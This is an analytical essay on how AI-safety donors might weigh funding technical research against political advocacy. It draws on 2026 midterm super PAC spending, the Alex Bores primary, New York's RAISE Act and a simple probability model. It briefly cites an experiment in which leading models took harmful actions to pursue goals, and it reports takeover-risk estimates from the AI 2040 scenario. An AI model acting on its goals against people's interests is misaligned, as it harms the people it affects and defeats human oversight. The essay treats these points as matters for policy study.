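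More advocates might be needed because persuasion is slow. In one experiment, ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the more effective methods known, moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A single half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser probably achieves very little. Officials are more likely to take a problem seriously when several people raise it independently, so funders may be wrong to refuse to pay two groups for the same work.

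Events may persuade officials better than advocates do. The think tank's head concedes that Anthropic's Mythos model may have done more to make officials aware of cyber risk than every civil society group combined. But many officials suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating to promote itself, and few went on to consider other dangers. The advocates' best material also comes from research. The think tank's head shows nearly every audience an experiment in which leading models took harmful actions to achieve their goals.

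The argument is most convincing for cheap measures that companies neglect. It is least convincing for systems that nobody knows how to make safe, because political will could provide more time but not a method for making them safe. Its proponent discloses running an organisation that would gain from the change.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for strong safety laws, including a licensing system for advanced AI, until it ran out of money in 2025. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff and organised eight briefings. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, one of which gave more powers to a safety office. It also endorsed a congressional candidate, Tom Kean Jr., who later questioned AI companies about their security promises in language similar to the group's.

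A former employee admits that nobody really knows how much difference this made. The employee at first blamed the closure mainly on funders' bias towards research but, after talking to people who knew the funders, gave more weight to the group's own mistakes. It had hired too fast, given some people the wrong jobs, and lost two members of its founding team early.

Its former director has a different complaint, that funders never told him what results they expected. He asks how many bills they thought a group should be able to amend for $2 million. If the whole $2 million had gone to the 406 meetings, each would have cost nearly $5,000. Whether that was good value depends on whether any of the meetings changed a law. Without an agreed standard for success, the closure is weak evidence about advocacy in general.

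### The November 2026 midterms

Two opposing networks of super PACs tried to influence AI policy through the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, funded by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light federal regulation. Public First, led by two former congressmen, one Democratic and one Republican, wants stricter rules. Scripps News reports that its advocacy arm, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

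*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go to election campaigns. This condition may matter less than it appears, because using Anthropic's money for lobbying and staff can free up other donors' money for elections.

The first results, as NDTV Profit reported them, seem to favour the industry:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
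|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 | 41, with two races not yet called |
| Largest bet on one primary | $15 million for Alex Bores, who lost | $8 million against Bores |

However, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning without help, and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect about 43 wins out of 48 even if its money has no effect.

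In *Election results*, White's tracker of AI and crypto money separates competitive seats from safe ones for this reason. Ritchie Torres, for example, won a safely Democratic seat in New York with $2.8 million of super PAC support, but all except $5,000 of it went to his primary, so his victory in November doesn't show what the money achieved.

Leading the Future did worse in competitive races, where most of its candidates lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays a report in WIRED. The network and a closely linked group spent $4 million to $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to a Democrat who had promised more protection for children online.

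Public First's record is also hard to interpret. Suppose nine of its 17 candidates had a 70% chance of winning without its help and the other eight had a 30% chance. About nine would win on average, but luck alone would typically move that number by two in either direction. If the money raised every candidate's chance by ten percentage points, it would add only 1.7 wins on average. That effect would be too small to detect in one election, and each extra seat would have cost about $37 million.

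National politics probably mattered more than either network. *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers, although most of the billionaires' money favoured Republicans. Two thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Candidates who promised to regulate AI therefore had an advantage that did not come from safety donors' money.

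Two of Public First's winners nonetheless bring unusual expertise in AI legislation to the House of Representatives. Scott Wiener wrote California's law on advanced AI, and Manny Rutinel helped write Colorado's. The value of the network's spending depends on whether they would have won without it and on what they do in office.

### The Alex Bores primary

Public First's most expensive campaign failed. Alex Bores, a computer scientist in New York's state assembly, was the lead sponsor of the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat covering part of Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win. His programme included independent safety tests for leading models and a possible kill switch.

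Leading the Future made Bores its first target and spent more than $8 million against him. It was copying Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent over $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, partly to frighten other politicians. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for working at Palantir in the past, although one of Palantir's founders was a donor to the group.

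Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* counted more than $19 million in super PAC support for Bores. Over $13 million came from the Public First network, which later put its own spending at $15 million. Another $3.3 million came from a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from a group backed by AI workers and people connected to effective altruism.

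Micah Lasher, Bores's main opponent, had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor. Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor, also spent at least $10 million supporting him. When this is added to Leading the Future's $8 million, the two sides spent similar amounts, so the race can't show what a large sum achieves when nobody matches it.

Lasher won on 23 June, beating Bores by four or five points. Transformer reported a lead of 39% to 35% with 87% of the votes counted, while Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* reported 39.1% to 34%. President Kennedy's grandson finished third.

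Bores did better than early forecasts suggested. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% the day before the vote. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, while polls in May showed a gap of four points or less, and some had him ahead. His supporters' advertising may have helped, but much of their money was spent late in the race, after some of the improvement. The national press coverage that followed the industry's attack may also have helped.

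A win for Bores would also have changed less than the spending suggests. Lasher had promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres and to resist abuses of AI by the government. In his victory speech he said he would take instructions from neither AI company. Safety donors were therefore paying to elect an expert over a fairly sympathetic newcomer, which makes much less difference than electing an expert over an opponent of regulation.

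The victory lost the industry donations. OpenAI employees protested about Leading the Future's part in it, and Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he would give no more. Sledge suggests that this one primary may have persuaded the AI super PACs to keep a lower profile. If so, the losing campaign helped safety donors, though they are unlikely to have planned it that way. But other legislators may have concluded that sponsoring an AI bill would bring an $8 million campaign against them.

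### What experiments say about campaign money

Field experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers choose at random who receives a message. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that advertising and contact, such as leaflets and doorstep visits, had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections, where most voters already had a party.

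Persuasion worked better in primaries and in votes on specific proposals, where party labels give voters less guidance. It also worked when campaigns reached voters long before election day, but that effect faded. There is less evidence on television advertising, where super PACs spend much of their money, than on calls, letters and visits. The findings still give safety donors a reason to prefer primaries to general elections, as both AI networks did in 2026.

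Money can also bring influence without changing who wins. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. The members had all donated to campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that they were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told this. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

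This helps explain Leading the Future's spending on safe seats. A gift to a candidate who is sure to win can't affect the election, but it may help the donor get a meeting afterwards. Access is also worth more to people who want to block laws than to people who want to pass them. Suppose a bill has to get past a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, with an 80% chance at each stage. Its chance of becoming law is 41%. An opponent who halves the chance at one stage cuts that to 20%, while a supporter who raises the chance at one stage to 90% increases it only to 46%.

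People who work at AI companies can also give directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees had given campaigns more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, including $186,000 for Bores and over $110,000 for Wiener. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000. Candidates can spend this money on whatever they need most, such as staff or rallies. Federal law also entitles candidates, but not super PACs, to broadcasters' lowest advertising rates in the weeks before an election.

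The law lets each person give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Raising $1 million for one candidate therefore takes at least 143 people, which rules out a single rich donor but is possible for a few hundred well-paid employees who agree with one another.

### Placing experts in government

Donors can also pay for people who advise politicians. The former director of the Center for AI Policy estimates that the average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. An engineer who joins a congressional office for a year can read the bills, explain the technology and notice when a lobbyist's claim is false.

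The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in government since 1973. The Horizon Institute for Public Service similarly places specialists in AI and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows, about a tenth of the amount it granted to OpenAI.

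In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon's fellows were working in congressional offices and agencies that were shaping AI policy. Critics complained that the fellows were paid by a billionaire's foundation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. They feared the fellows would shift attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to licensing rules that large companies could easily afford. Horizon denied telling fellows what to think. Two months later, Politico reported that technology companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

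In both stories, an adviser paid by an outside funder may give honest advice and still share the funder's blind spots, because the funder chose the programme that selected the adviser. Publishing the source of each salary would help, as would funding from several donors who disagree with each other.

Influence gained through officials can also be lost quickly. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

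Programmes usually report how many people they place, which is easier to count than what those people change. ML4Good, which runs short courses in AI safety, says that about 150 of its roughly 400 former students now work in the field, some at the European Union's AI Office or the UK's AI Security Institute. Many would probably have entered the field anyway, since people who apply to such courses already want such jobs. A funder could learn more by choosing at random between equally good finalists and, a few years later, comparing the careers of those accepted with those turned away.

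Few programmes train people to lobby. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy counted more than ten programmes that prepare people for AI safety research and none that lead directly into advocacy. A donor who accepts the case for building political will but can't find a group worth funding might fund a programme that trains advocates.

### When the donor becomes the story

Carrick Flynn's defeat in 2022 shows how political money can harm the candidate it is meant to help. Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI policy and pandemics, ran in a Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon, where few voters knew him. A super PAC funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him, an unusually large sum for such a race.

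Local reporters and rival candidates asked why a cryptocurrency billionaire cared so much about the seat. When the national party's super PAC also spent nearly $1 million on Flynn, the other candidates jointly condemned the spending. He received about 18% of the vote, half as much as the winner, Andrea Salinas. Flynn might have lost even without Bankman-Fried's money, as new candidates usually do, but the money became the main issue of his campaign. If he had won, he would have had to explain his connection to Bankman-Fried during his first term, while Bankman-Fried faced trial for fraud.

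Bores had a public record, so his supporters' money did him less harm, though his opponents still accused him of being beholden to billionaires. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group and has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates prefer to have their own campaigns fully funded before money goes to outside groups, because they can't control those groups and can be damaged by their mistakes.

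Industry money became even more of a burden. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats across the country campaigning against technology companies and their donors. That may help safety groups in the short term, but it could also turn AI regulation into a Democratic cause. A bill normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so it will fail if nearly every Republican opposes it. Until then, concern about advanced AI had been fairly evenly split between the parties. By one mid-2026 count, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress had discussed it.

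Public First tries to avoid this by supporting both parties. One of its candidates, the Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. A donor who wants a federal law passed might reasonably prefer one more Republican like her to several more Democrats, since Democrats who want to regulate AI are no longer rare.

Politicians can also fail to support the policies their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, has called for federal guardrails. Politicians backed by safety donors may change their minds just as easily after the election.

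A politician who stays loyal to donors can be a problem too. Anthropic sells AI and could benefit from rules that burden smaller competitors or leave its own products unregulated. A legislator who depends on money from Anthropic's employees may be slow to investigate the company. Safety donors with no stake in any AI company could reduce this risk by paying a larger share of campaign costs, or by supporting candidates who have already voted against an AI company's interests.

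### From sympathetic politicians to binding law

The RAISE Act is among the best evidence that a single well-informed legislator can produce a binding law. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. From January 2027, it requires large AI developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Wiener's law in California imposes similar duties. California's governor vetoed Wiener's earlier, stronger bill in 2024 after heavy industry lobbying.

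Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes that weakened it. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and Hochul's version cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate. The negotiated version also dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

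Campaign donors deserve little credit for the law. Bores was already in the state assembly, and Public First didn't exist when the legislature passed his bill. But the case suggests that state legislators who understand AI can be very valuable, and their elections usually cost a small fraction of the $27 million that AI super PACs spent on the Manhattan primary. No comparable federal law has followed, and the legislators elected in November 2026 had not yet taken their seats by the end of the year.

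The federal government had meanwhile chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

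The accord covers most of the leading American developers and, unlike the RAISE Act, asks for outside audits. If all six companies keep their word, it could do more for safety than a state reporting law. But a company that breaks the accord faces only embarrassment, and Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to pause. Under the RAISE Act, hiding an incident from New York's regulators is illegal, even if the fine is small. Neither the accord nor the Act would have prevented OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in October if its leaders had wanted to.

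State laws may not last, because Leading the Future's donors want a single national framework that could override the laws in New York and California. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but an order can't repeal a state law, so the industry needs Congress to act. The difficulty of getting a bill through Congress usually hinders safety groups, but here it helps them because they have to stop a bill at only one stage. Defending the existing laws could therefore achieve more per dollar than trying to pass a new one.

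## How to compare the next grant

A donor needs a common measure to compare defending a state law with funding another year of technical research. The obvious one is how much each grant changes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Nobody can observe that chance, but a donor who writes down what it depends on can see which beliefs matter to the choice.

### A model with four chances

This model is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses four chances:

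- t: an adequate safety method exists by the time someone builds a dangerous system.
- q: the decision-makers at that time act responsibly, so they use the method if there is one and hold back if there isn't.
- d: responsible decision-makers succeed by delay when no method exists.
- u: companies adopt an existing method even without responsible decision-makers, perhaps because it is cheap or customers want it.

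Responsible decision-makers succeed if a method exists, or if none does and delay works. Others succeed only if a method exists and companies adopt it anyway. The chance of success is therefore

S = q[t + (1 − t)d] + (1 − q)tu

Raising t by one percentage point raises S by q(1 − d) + (1 − q)u points, because a new method makes no difference where responsible leaders would have succeeded by delaying or where careless leaders would ignore it. Raising q by one point raises S by t(1 − u) + (1 − t)d points, because better leaders make no difference where companies would have adopted the method anyway.

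If t is 30%, q is 20%, d is 30% and u is 40%, then S is about 20%. The table shows what one more percentage point of t or q is worth, and what happens if one of the four chances changes.

| Change to the example | Value of a point of t | Value of a point of q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| u is 0 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| u is 80% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| d is 0 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| d is 80% | 0.36 | 0.74 |
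| t is 70% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| q is 60% | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The answer depends mainly on u. If the other three chances stay as they are, a point of t is worth more than a point of q when u is above about 34%, and less when u is below that. Two donors who agree about how hard alignment is and how few leaders are trustworthy could still reach opposite conclusions if only one of them expects careless companies to adopt good methods.

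Better methods and better leaders make each other more valuable if d and u add up to less than 100%, and less valuable if they add up to more. For example, if delay nearly always works, a responsible leader has little need for a new method.

A donor can also try to raise u or d. A point of u is worth 0.24, and a point of d is worth 0.14. Making an existing method cheaper raises u. If u is 0, a point of u is worth more than a point of t, so a donor who expects careless companies to adopt nothing voluntarily should prefer making existing methods cheaper to inventing new ones.

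The model treats success as all or nothing and assumes that t and q don't affect each other. It also leaves out coups and gradual disempowerment, which obedient systems could make easier.

### How often companies adopt methods unasked

An essay in the newsletter The Counterfactual correctly argues that without legislation "every technical safety advance is effectively optional", but companies still adopt some of these advances voluntarily. For example, no law required them to use RLHF, but they adopted it because it made chatbots easier to sell.

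Some work that donors paid for has spread too. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists Cybench, a test of hacking ability that testers now run on leading models before release. It also says that the UK AI Security Institute has taken up the research on controlling untrustworthy AI that Redwood Research pioneered with Coefficient's support. These examples suggest that u is above zero, but Coefficient chose them, and neither involves a company making a large sacrifice.

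The value of u depends on the method. It might be 80% for a cheap monitor and close to zero for a design that makes a system half as useful. But the methods that companies adopt most readily are also the ones they would most likely have developed without a donor. Suppose a cheap monitor has a u of 80% but a 70% chance of being developed without the grant. A point of t from that grant is worth 0.78 × 0.3, or 0.23. For a costly method with a u of 10% and only a 10% chance of being developed anyway, a point of t is worth 0.22 × 0.9, or 0.20. A donor who looked only at adoption would think the monitor more than three times as good.

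### What a dollar buys

The model gives the value of a point but doesn't estimate how much it costs to gain one. Michael Dickens, who surveyed the field in 2025 for the research group Rethink Priorities, chose to focus on advocacy mainly because it gets so little money. He points out that many grantmakers already look for neglected technical research. He did not seriously estimate the two budgets, but Rethink Priorities' summary of his survey uses "quick estimates" to put funding for turning safety ideas into law and practice at less than a tenth of the funding for research.

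Suppose returns diminish in the usual way, so that doubling the money in either area always buys the same number of points. The next dollar then buys ten times as many points in the area with a tenth of the money. With u at 40%, the next steering dollar would do about 8.5 times as much good as the next research dollar, rather than ten times, because a point of q is worth slightly less than a point of t.

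But in politics, opponents spend money too. Suppose influence depends on a side's share of total spending. If safety groups spend $10 million against an industry's $100 million, another $1 million raises their share by 0.8 percentage points. If they already spend $50 million, it raises their share by 0.4 points. The return is about half as large, whereas under the doubling rule it would be one fifth as large. So when opponents spend heavily, a small advocacy budget is weaker evidence that another grant would be good value.

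The Counterfactual argues instead that media and politics can absorb billions of dollars, while research can't because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. But a field can absorb money without achieving much. The essay's own example, a documentary called the AI Doc, had an Oscar-winning director but sold only about 64,000 tickets in American cinemas. The essay proposes making films for streaming services, since *The Social Dilemma* reached 100 million households through Netflix. That may work, but one success chosen in hindsight is weak evidence of how the average film would do.

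The essay also suggests hiring senior researchers away from AI companies at $500,000 to $1 million a year, which would let research absorb more money. At those rates, $1 billion would pay for 1,000 to 2,000 of them for a year, if that many were willing to move.

Staff time is the scarce resource for the largest funders. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures into AI grants in 2026. It also explains that finding people to fill a gap takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications. A funder with money to spare should therefore rank grants by the good they do per hour of staff time, and a donor with little money should rank them by the good they do per dollar. Suppose one $10 million research grant takes 100 hours to assess, and twenty small advocacy grants totaling $10 million take 1,000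 hours. The advocacy grants would together have to do ten times as much good as the research grant to match it per hour of staff time.

### Harm from either kind of grant

Both kinds of grant can backfire. If a developer offsets 30% of a safety gain by moving faster, each point of t is worth 0.32 instead of 0.46. If research also brings release forward, it may leave less time for delay to work, and each point lost from d subtracts another 0.14.

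A political campaign can make things worse by turning safety into a partisan cause or by tying a candidate to an unpopular donor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a steering grant lowers q by as much as it was meant to raise it. The grant's expected value then falls by a fifth, from 0.39 to 0.31 per point, which is almost the same as the technical grant's value after its own losses. If the damage would be three times the hoped-for gain, a 25% chance of backfiring cancels the expected benefit.

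Dickens takes seriously the risk that advocacy backfires, partly because people he respects believe it does so by default, though he doesn't understand why they think so. In the studies he reviewed, peaceful protests increased public support, and he infers, without direct evidence, that milder forms of advocacy are unlikely to do worse. He does think that much past advocacy backfired by telling people how important AI would be, which encouraged some of them to build it. He recommends stressing the danger of AI instead of its importance.

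Weak laws could also do harm, because legislators who have passed one may feel they have done enough. After a brief look at historical cases, Dickens concluded that weak regulation leads to stronger regulation more often than not, but he also found cases where it did not.

### How much better decisions could reduce the risk

The most detailed published estimates of the value of better decisions accompany *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and three others wrote it. Its main proposal, Plan A, is a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development and check each other's compliance. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The lettered plans follow a 2025 scheme that sorted possible futures by how much political will there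 would be to reduce the risk. Another of the six, a researcher at Redwood Research, devised that scheme.

Lifland estimated each plan's chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, assuming somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives these estimates, along with the range of odds that five of the authors put on each plan happening.

| Plan | Time from automated programming to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding takeover | Odds that it happens |
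|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

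On these numbers, moving from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 47 percentage points, while moving from D to C raises it by only 15. The value of better decision-makers therefore depends on which decisions they control. A conscientious company head can bring about something like Plan C, but only governments can bring about Plan A. Shifting one point of probability from D to A is worth about three times as much as shifting it to C, so influencing one company may be the better use of money if it costs less than a third as much per point.

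The invented numbers in the four-chance model give 0.39 for a point of q, between the 0.47 and 0.15 implied by Lifland's estimates. This is only partly reassuring, because his figures are judgements too. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. His co-authors don't fully agree with him or with one another. The Redwood researcher's estimates imply a gap of about 26 points between today's effort and a strong international agreement. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo cites about a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, whereas Lifland's figure leaves a 28% chance of takeover. The same interview gives odds of 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it.

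The paper also can't estimate how much a grant would change the odds of each plan, and a donor needs that number as much as the other. If a $10 million campaign shifted a tenth of a percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, it would lower the chance of takeover by about 0.05 percentage points. If the campaign didn't change the odds, Plan A's advantages would not be a reason to fund it.

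Technical work, on the other hand, can help under every plan. Plan C depends on it most, because the leading company has only months to make its systems safe. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes how the company might do this, assuming that a responsible company is in the lead and that its leaders will accept delays that require large sacrifices. In the model's terms, the roadmap describes how to raise t in a future where q has already turned out well.

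Delay may also depend on technical work. Kokotajlo thinks that even a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers alone to solve alignment. If a slowdown succeeds, he expects it to be because large numbers of trustworthy AI systems joined the research, and someone has to make those systems trustworthy first. A slowdown also needs equipment to check that data centres aren't training forbidden models. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost at single-digit billions of dollars, and Kokotajlo urges hardware engineers to start building the devices now. A donor who pays for them is funding technical research whose main effect is to raise d.

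### Claims that some gifts do several times as much good

Several people have published estimates of how many times more valuable one gift is than another. A donor could easily misuse these multiples because they compare different things.

*AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, October 2025) asked which advocacy groups would make the best use of further donations. Zach Stein-Perlman, who was offering to advise larger donors, replied that some gifts to politicians and PACs "seem 5x as impactful as the best c4s", but he showed no calculation. He added that such gifts were public, more complicated, and open only to US permanent residents.

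Some political gifts may be unusually good, because the legal limit on gifts to a candidate can leave a good candidate short of money even with a rich supporter. But Stein-Perlman made his claim before two AI networks spent more than $110 million on the 2026 elections, and the best opportunities may have become scarcer since. His multiple also compares political gifts with gifts to advocacy groups, not with research funding, so it gives a donor who thinks advocacy groups achieve nothing no reason to give to politicians.

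Coefficient Giving says it can usually point outside donors to gifts that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures makes in AI safety. This multiple compares an outside donor's money with Good Ventures' money, not research with politics. Coefficient gives several reasons for the difference, including that Good Ventures passes up some good groups, some of them conservative. Another is that policy groups gain credibility from funders who resemble the people they want to persuade, so a European group benefits from European money.

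Coefficient's third reason is that many groups want only a minority of their budget to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures. Good Ventures' dollar would otherwise have gone to another grant, so the match adds only the difference in good done between the two grants. If the group does m times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant, the donor's dollar achieves m and the unlocked dollar adds m − 1, for a total of 2m − 1. If m is 1, the match adds nothing. A total of two to five requires an m between 1.5 and 3, so the group has to be clearly better than Good Ventures' marginal grant before the match helps much.

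Coefficient is judging its own recommendations, and it has an interest in attracting donors. It also admits that it was slow to see that advances in AI were making technical work more valuable, and it was glad that a smaller fund had moved first. This is some evidence that independent donors can find good grants the largest funder has missed, including in research.

*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) makes the strongest case for funding research when politics looks hopeless. Fox thought the public was paying too little attention to AI for politicians to risk costly safety laws, so he proposed that governments fund alignment research instead. He estimated that the world spent at most $400 million a year on alignment, and that eleven countries could raise the total almost tenfold by adding 1% of their research spending. This funding would be cheap and hard to turn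 into a partisan issue.

The model seems to count against Fox. If q is low and nothing can raise it, research helps mainly through u, and Fox himself describes companies hurrying to entrench themselves before the public notices. His best answer is that even failed research would be useful. If a large and serious effort didn't find a way to control powerful AI, scientists could tell officials so, and officials would have a reason to slow down. Research would then raise q as well as t, a link the model leaves out. The fund would also need a political campaign, because Fox is addressing governments, so a private donor who wanted it would have to pay for lobbying or policy work rather than research.

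Part of Fox's premise is now weaker. He expected an alarming event within one to three years, and the Hugging Face break-in came 16 months after he wrote. Voters and Congress have paid more attention to AI since then.

### How soon a grant takes effect

A grant is useful only if it takes effect before the decisions it is meant to influence. Dickens argues that much current safety work would help mainly if transformative AI were more than 15 years away, while forecasts give it a 25% to 75% chance of arriving within five to ten years. He applies this to policy research as well as technical research, since academics might need 10 to 20 years to agree on how to govern AI.

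Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that dangerous systems arrive and make further preparation useless. A grant that takes effect after one year keeps 80% of its expected value, and one that takes five years keeps 33%. The slower grant must then do about 2.4 times as much good to be equally worthwhile. Technical work and steering each include faster and slower grants. The risk of running out of time favours testing a current model over paying for a doctorate, and briefing officials already in office over training future candidates.

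Donors can also keep their money and spend it later, for example on computing power for AI systems that do safety research. One 2026 estimate is that giving AI safety nonprofits another $1 billion now would lower the chance of AI takeover by about 0.15 percentage points. For $1 billion put towards computing power once AI research is largely automated, the estimate is 0.04 points, or perhaps 0.1 with better investing. Its author calls the figures unstable and doesn't justify them in detail. The author also estimates that funding all the field's nonprofits until superintelligence would cost about $7 billion in today's money, while donors may eventually have more than $100 billion. If that is even roughly right, waiting makes sense for part of a very large fortune but for hardly any small donors.

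### How well anyone can check the results

Technical results are easier to check than political ones, at least at first, because another team can run the same test on the same model. But repeating the test only confirms the score, and the donor cares whether the method would work on a dangerous model. A method that removes deception from a small model may do nothing for a dangerous one. With grants for better decision-makers, the donor's uncertainty is about what the grant caused. A new law is obviously relevant to how companies behave, but the donor can't tell whether the grant helped to pass it.

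Ease of checking can therefore mislead a funder. A foundation that renews the grants with the clearest results will drift towards benchmarks and head counts, even if a harder-to-measure campaign does more good. The funder and grantee can limit this by agreeing in advance on what would count as failure. An advocacy group might agree that the funder should stop if no office has adopted any of its proposed text after 18 months. A research group might agree that if no company or institute has tried its method by then, the method probably costs too much or solves the wrong problem. Neither outcome would prove anything about catastrophe, but each would be a reason for the funder to revise its estimate of u or of the price of q.

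### What the donor is free to give, and what the donor owns

The best grant for the field may not be the best grant for a particular donor. An individual who pays for research that a foundation would have funded has mostly saved the foundation money. This is a reason for individuals to give to the lobbying groups and candidates that foundations can't easily support, unless a tax deduction or company match makes giving to research the better use of their money.

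The type of account that holds a donor's money can affect the choice of grant more than the donor's beliefs do. One donor who favours a ban on superintelligence planned to give $40,000 in 2025 to PauseAI US, a charity that organises protests and letters to Congress. The donor chose it partly because most of their charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, which could not support political groups. Donors who expect to want to fund such groups later are better off deciding before they move their shares into this kind of account.

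Employees of AI companies are about to become some of the largest donors, and critics expect them to favour research that their employers like. One predicts that most of Anthropic's money will go to the kind of inoffensive work that AI companies already do. Another guesses that only about a sixth of the founders' wealth, and a slightly smaller share of the staff's, will reach good AI safety work.

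This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose an employee believes that q and u are both 60%, because they trust their managers and have watched the company adopt new safeguards. If t and d are both 30%, a point of t is worth 0.66 and a point of q is worth 0.33, so research looks twice as good. An outsider who puts q at 20% and u at zero would value a point of q at 3.6 times a point of t. The employee knows more about the company, but their colleagues, career and fortune also make a high estimate comfortable.

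Some evidence counts against this worry. Anthropic has helped to fund a group that wants stricter rules, and has said it expects it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its employees have also donated to candidates who wrote AI safety laws. But supporting rules that their employer already accepts is weak evidence of employees' independence. Funding groups that want limits the company opposes, or auditors who might embarrass it, would be stronger evidence.

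Employees can reduce their conflict of interest. They could write down their estimates of q and u before looking at any applications, and ask someone who owns no AI shares to do the same. If the two sets of estimates lead to different grants, employees could let the other person choose half of the grants. Selling their shares as soon as the rules allow would also help, because a donor with no stake loses no money if a regulator delays a release.

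### Why the field should fund both

A small donor's gift barely changes t or q, so it makes sense to give everything to whichever grant looks best. Splitting $50,000 between research and advocacy because of uncertainty has no benefit in this model. S is already a chance of success, so a donor who is unsure about u can use its average value. If u is equally likely to be zero or 40%, the donor can treat it as 20%, which makes a point of t worth 0.30 and a point of q worth 0.45.

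A large donor's giving lowers the return on further grants in the same area, which is a reason to split the money between the two areas. Suppose the points gained in each area grow with the square root of the total spent there, so four times the money buys twice the effect, and the same total buys the same number of points in either area. Suppose also that other funders already spend $90 million on research and $10 million on steering, and that a new donor has $100 million to give.

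| u | Best use of the whole $200 million | What the new donor should add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $14 million research, $186 million steering | All $100 million to steering |
| 40% | $116 million research, $84 million steering | $26 million research, $74 million steering |
| 80% | $179 million research, $21 million steering | $89 million research, $11 million steering |

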